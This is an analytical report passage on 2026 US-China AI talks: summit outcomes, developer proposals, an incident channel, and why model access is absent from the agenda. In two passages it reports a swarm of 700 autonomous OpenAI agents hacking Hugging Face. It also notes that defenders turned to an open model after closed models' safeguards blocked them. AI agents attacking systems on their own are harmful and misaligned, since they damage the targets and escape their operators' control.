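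Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that both had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and he called this one of the main achievements of the trip (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither he nor the other public accounts of the summit mentioned access to models. The negotiators may have discussed it privately, but neither side announced any result.

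### What the companies proposed

OpenAI had suggested something more ambitious as Trump arrived in Beijing in May. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said the company would support an international AI body led by the United States, with China as a member. He compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and suggested building it by linking CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, to similar institutes abroad, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S.*

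The comparison with the IAEA does not show how much OpenAI would let foreigners see. The IAEA publishes safety standards, which a country can adopt without admitting anyone, but it also inspects nuclear sites. Lehane's reported remarks concerned standards and safer systems. If the new body wanted to examine models, it would need the developers' agreement, as CAISI does. David Sacks thought the two countries might agree on cybersecurity standards, but that their need to protect themselves from each other would limit any further agreement.

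On 23 September, the day before Trump met Xi in Washington, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security. Both asked governments to write shared rules. Roytburg reports that Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Countries would start with small agreements that all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.
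2. They would build systems to verify each other's commitments.
3. They would set up a global alert system.

Altman also wanted fast, shared reporting of incidents, and said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

The governments adopted something like the third step and skipped the second. This is evidence against the idea that developers held back negotiators who wanted more verification. But Amodei's support for verification does not mean he would let Chinese officials examine Claude. Eleven days earlier he had written that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". Countries could check many commitments by monitoring chips and data centres instead of examining models.

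Other companies disagreed with them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who had helped delay Trump's testing order in May, said in an NBC News interview that week that he differed about what the industry needed. Clement Delangue, whose company Hugging Face hosts open models, told the Security Council that the greater risk was a few companies and countries controlling AI. OpenAI's agents had hacked his company in July. When his staff tried to defend it with closed American models, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model. Roytburg adds that a few rich companies could most easily afford extensive testing and verification, which gives Anthropic and OpenAI a commercial reason to favour these measures.

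These disagreements would matter if Beijing insisted on seeing every leading American model. Support from Anthropic and OpenAI would not enable Washington to promise access to Meta's models.

### Whether the negotiators consulted developers

Bessent was well placed to ask AI companies what they would let China see. People familiar with the matter described him as trusted by the private sector, according to *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). In June he had stood beside Trump at a G7 press conference, where the administration and the heads of leading AI companies discussed an American-led effort to coordinate global standards. But such contact does not show that he asked the companies about access for China.

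The most specific evidence is a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, cited by Stanciuc, that the American side intended to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. If the Americans did ask, the results are not public. After the New York session, Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, described private-sector involvement as a key element that was still missing. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, attended the Beijing and Washington summits, but Nvidia sells chips, and he could not have offered access to Claude or GPT.

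Even less is known about the Chinese side. The commerce ministry, MOFCOM, spent the summer consulting developers about export controls on AI, and it also announced the first session of the dialogue. There is no public account of the ministry asking developers about the talks with Washington, though it could easily have done so.

### Which agenda items need the companies

Governments could carry out much of the published agenda without developers, but the incident channel would depend on them heavily:

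| Item | What governments can do alone | What they need from developers |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Hold the meetings | Technical advice, if they want it |
| Exchange of testing practices | Share methods that officials own or that are already public | Permission to share the companies' own methods |
| Incident channel | Name contacts and report what officials detect | Prompt reports and records of what happened |
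| Human control of military decisions | Give orders to their own forces | Little, unless the systems need changing |
| Access to closed models (not on the agenda) | Very little, unless they hold a copy | Consent, or obedience to an order |

Officials don't need to name any model to discuss how to organise a team of testers who try to make models misbehave. Some of the material for such discussions is already public. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has tested models for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found its results similar to his company's.

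Singer would still limit the exchange. He thinks neither side should explain how it gets models to reveal sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could help someone cause harm. He wants the US government to work closely with developers so that officials don't accidentally give away company secrets, but to remember that the companies have their own interests. Developers who helped decide what was safe to share could narrow the exchange considerably but not stop it.

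The American government also has to decide who would represent it. CAISI has the agreements with developers, but the June order on model testing gave the leading roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) write in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that it is unclear whether the order's arrangements will connect to CAISI's work.

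The attack on Hugging Face shows why the incident channel needs developers. Lim and Kok describe a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents that acted autonomously. If a similar swarm broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing would want to know quickly whether the US government had ordered the attack. American officials could deny it, but only OpenAI would have the records of the agents' instructions and actions, and without those records a denial would clarify very little. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that a channel with fixed contacts and agreed categories of incident could clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis.

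A developer might be slow to hand those records over. It would be admitting a failure to its own government, and the details might reach Beijing and point to a weakness in its model. Anthropic promised in June to warn American officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, but that promise covers only one company and one kind of problem. Washington could therefore set up the channel on time and still have nothing useful to send through it, which would be close to what Putnam calls involuntary defection.

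The channel could also lead to requests for access. If Beijing doubted the American explanation of the attack on the bank, it might ask to question the model or see how the agents had behaved in tests. OpenAI would then have to decide during a crisis, without rules agreed beforehand, whether to cooperate.

### Why access is missing

The argument that companies resisted foreign access in these talks rests mainly on how developers have behaved elsewhere. Anthropic refused the request in Singapore, and several technology leaders got Trump to delay an order that concerned only American testers. Negotiators who remembered these cases might have left access out of their proposals without asking anyone, which would leave no public trace. But no report describes an American offer of access that developers opposed, and the two developers who addressed the Security Council wanted more verification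 than the governments agreed to.

The evidence for the governments' own caution is stronger. Bessent said in May that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance". *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that he warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. After Shenzhen, he called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. An official with these views would be unlikely to offer China supervised study of a model's weights, whatever the developers thought. Meanwhile, Beijing was drafting limits on exports of its own most sensitive AI technology.

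Each side also has reason to suspect the other's motives for talking. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, argued in July that dialogue lets Washington see China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities, and even learn how to exploit those vulnerabilities. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported her remarks, so any Chinese official could read them.

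But a wish to stay ahead better explains why there is no deep access than why there is no access at all. Washington would give away little by letting Chinese examiners send questions to a model already on sale in other countries, and it would gain if Beijing showed it an unreleased Chinese model in return.

There is less direct evidence that either side distrusted what the other would show. American officials could plausibly worry that China would present a weaker model as its best, but the distrust that people expressed in 2026 was mostly about theft. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor in May that talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation campaigns, probably with their government's knowledge, and China called the accusation groundless. Fear of theft is a reason to hide one's own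 models, but it does not show that either side doubted the value of seeing the other's.

The early stage of the talks may be enough to explain the gap. Only 60 days passed between the first session in New York and the Shenzhen summit, and countries rarely agree on inspections that quickly. George Chen of the Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that the substance would come only after the two sides had built trust. An incident channel is a natural first step because, as Sun argued, it only requires the two countries to recognise that they share vulnerabilities.

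If the talks are too new to have reached AI access, its absence from the agenda is almost no evidence about the companies. Suppose an analyst thinks American developers are equally likely to block access or allow it, and that even with willing developers there was only a 5 per cent chance that the two governments would put access on the agenda so soon. Its absence should then raise, from 50 to about 51 per cent, the analyst's estimate of the probability that the developers would block access.

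### What would separate the explanations

More than one explanation may be true, but they predict different things:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Company resistance | An early American draft that offered access until officials consulted developers | A developer offers access and its government refuses |
| Government secrecy | Officials forbid a willing developer to take part | A government offers access to a model that it controls itself |
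| Distrust of what would be shown | Negotiators drop access because they cannot confirm which model they would see | They still refuse when they have a reliable way to identify the model |
| Early stage | Access joins the agenda once the incident channel works | Several more rounds pass without it |

Much of this evidence would come from private drafts, which may stay secret for years. The last explanation, that the talks are off to a slow start, can be tested sooner at later meetings, beginning with the year's fourth summit, which the two leaders expect to hold in Miami in mid-December. One more summit without any mention of access would barely weaken that explanation, but two more years without any mention would make it less plausible.

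American and Chinese examiners could already download the same open-weight model, test it separately and compare their results. No developer could stop them, and there would be no secret weights to protect and no doubt about which model was being tested. Bessent told Axios in September that he expected the talks to cover open models as well as closed ones, but the published agenda does not include such an exercise, and a developer's veto cannot be the reason. Each side can test open models alone, so a joint exercise may have seemed to offer little, though it would be an easy way to compare testing methods.
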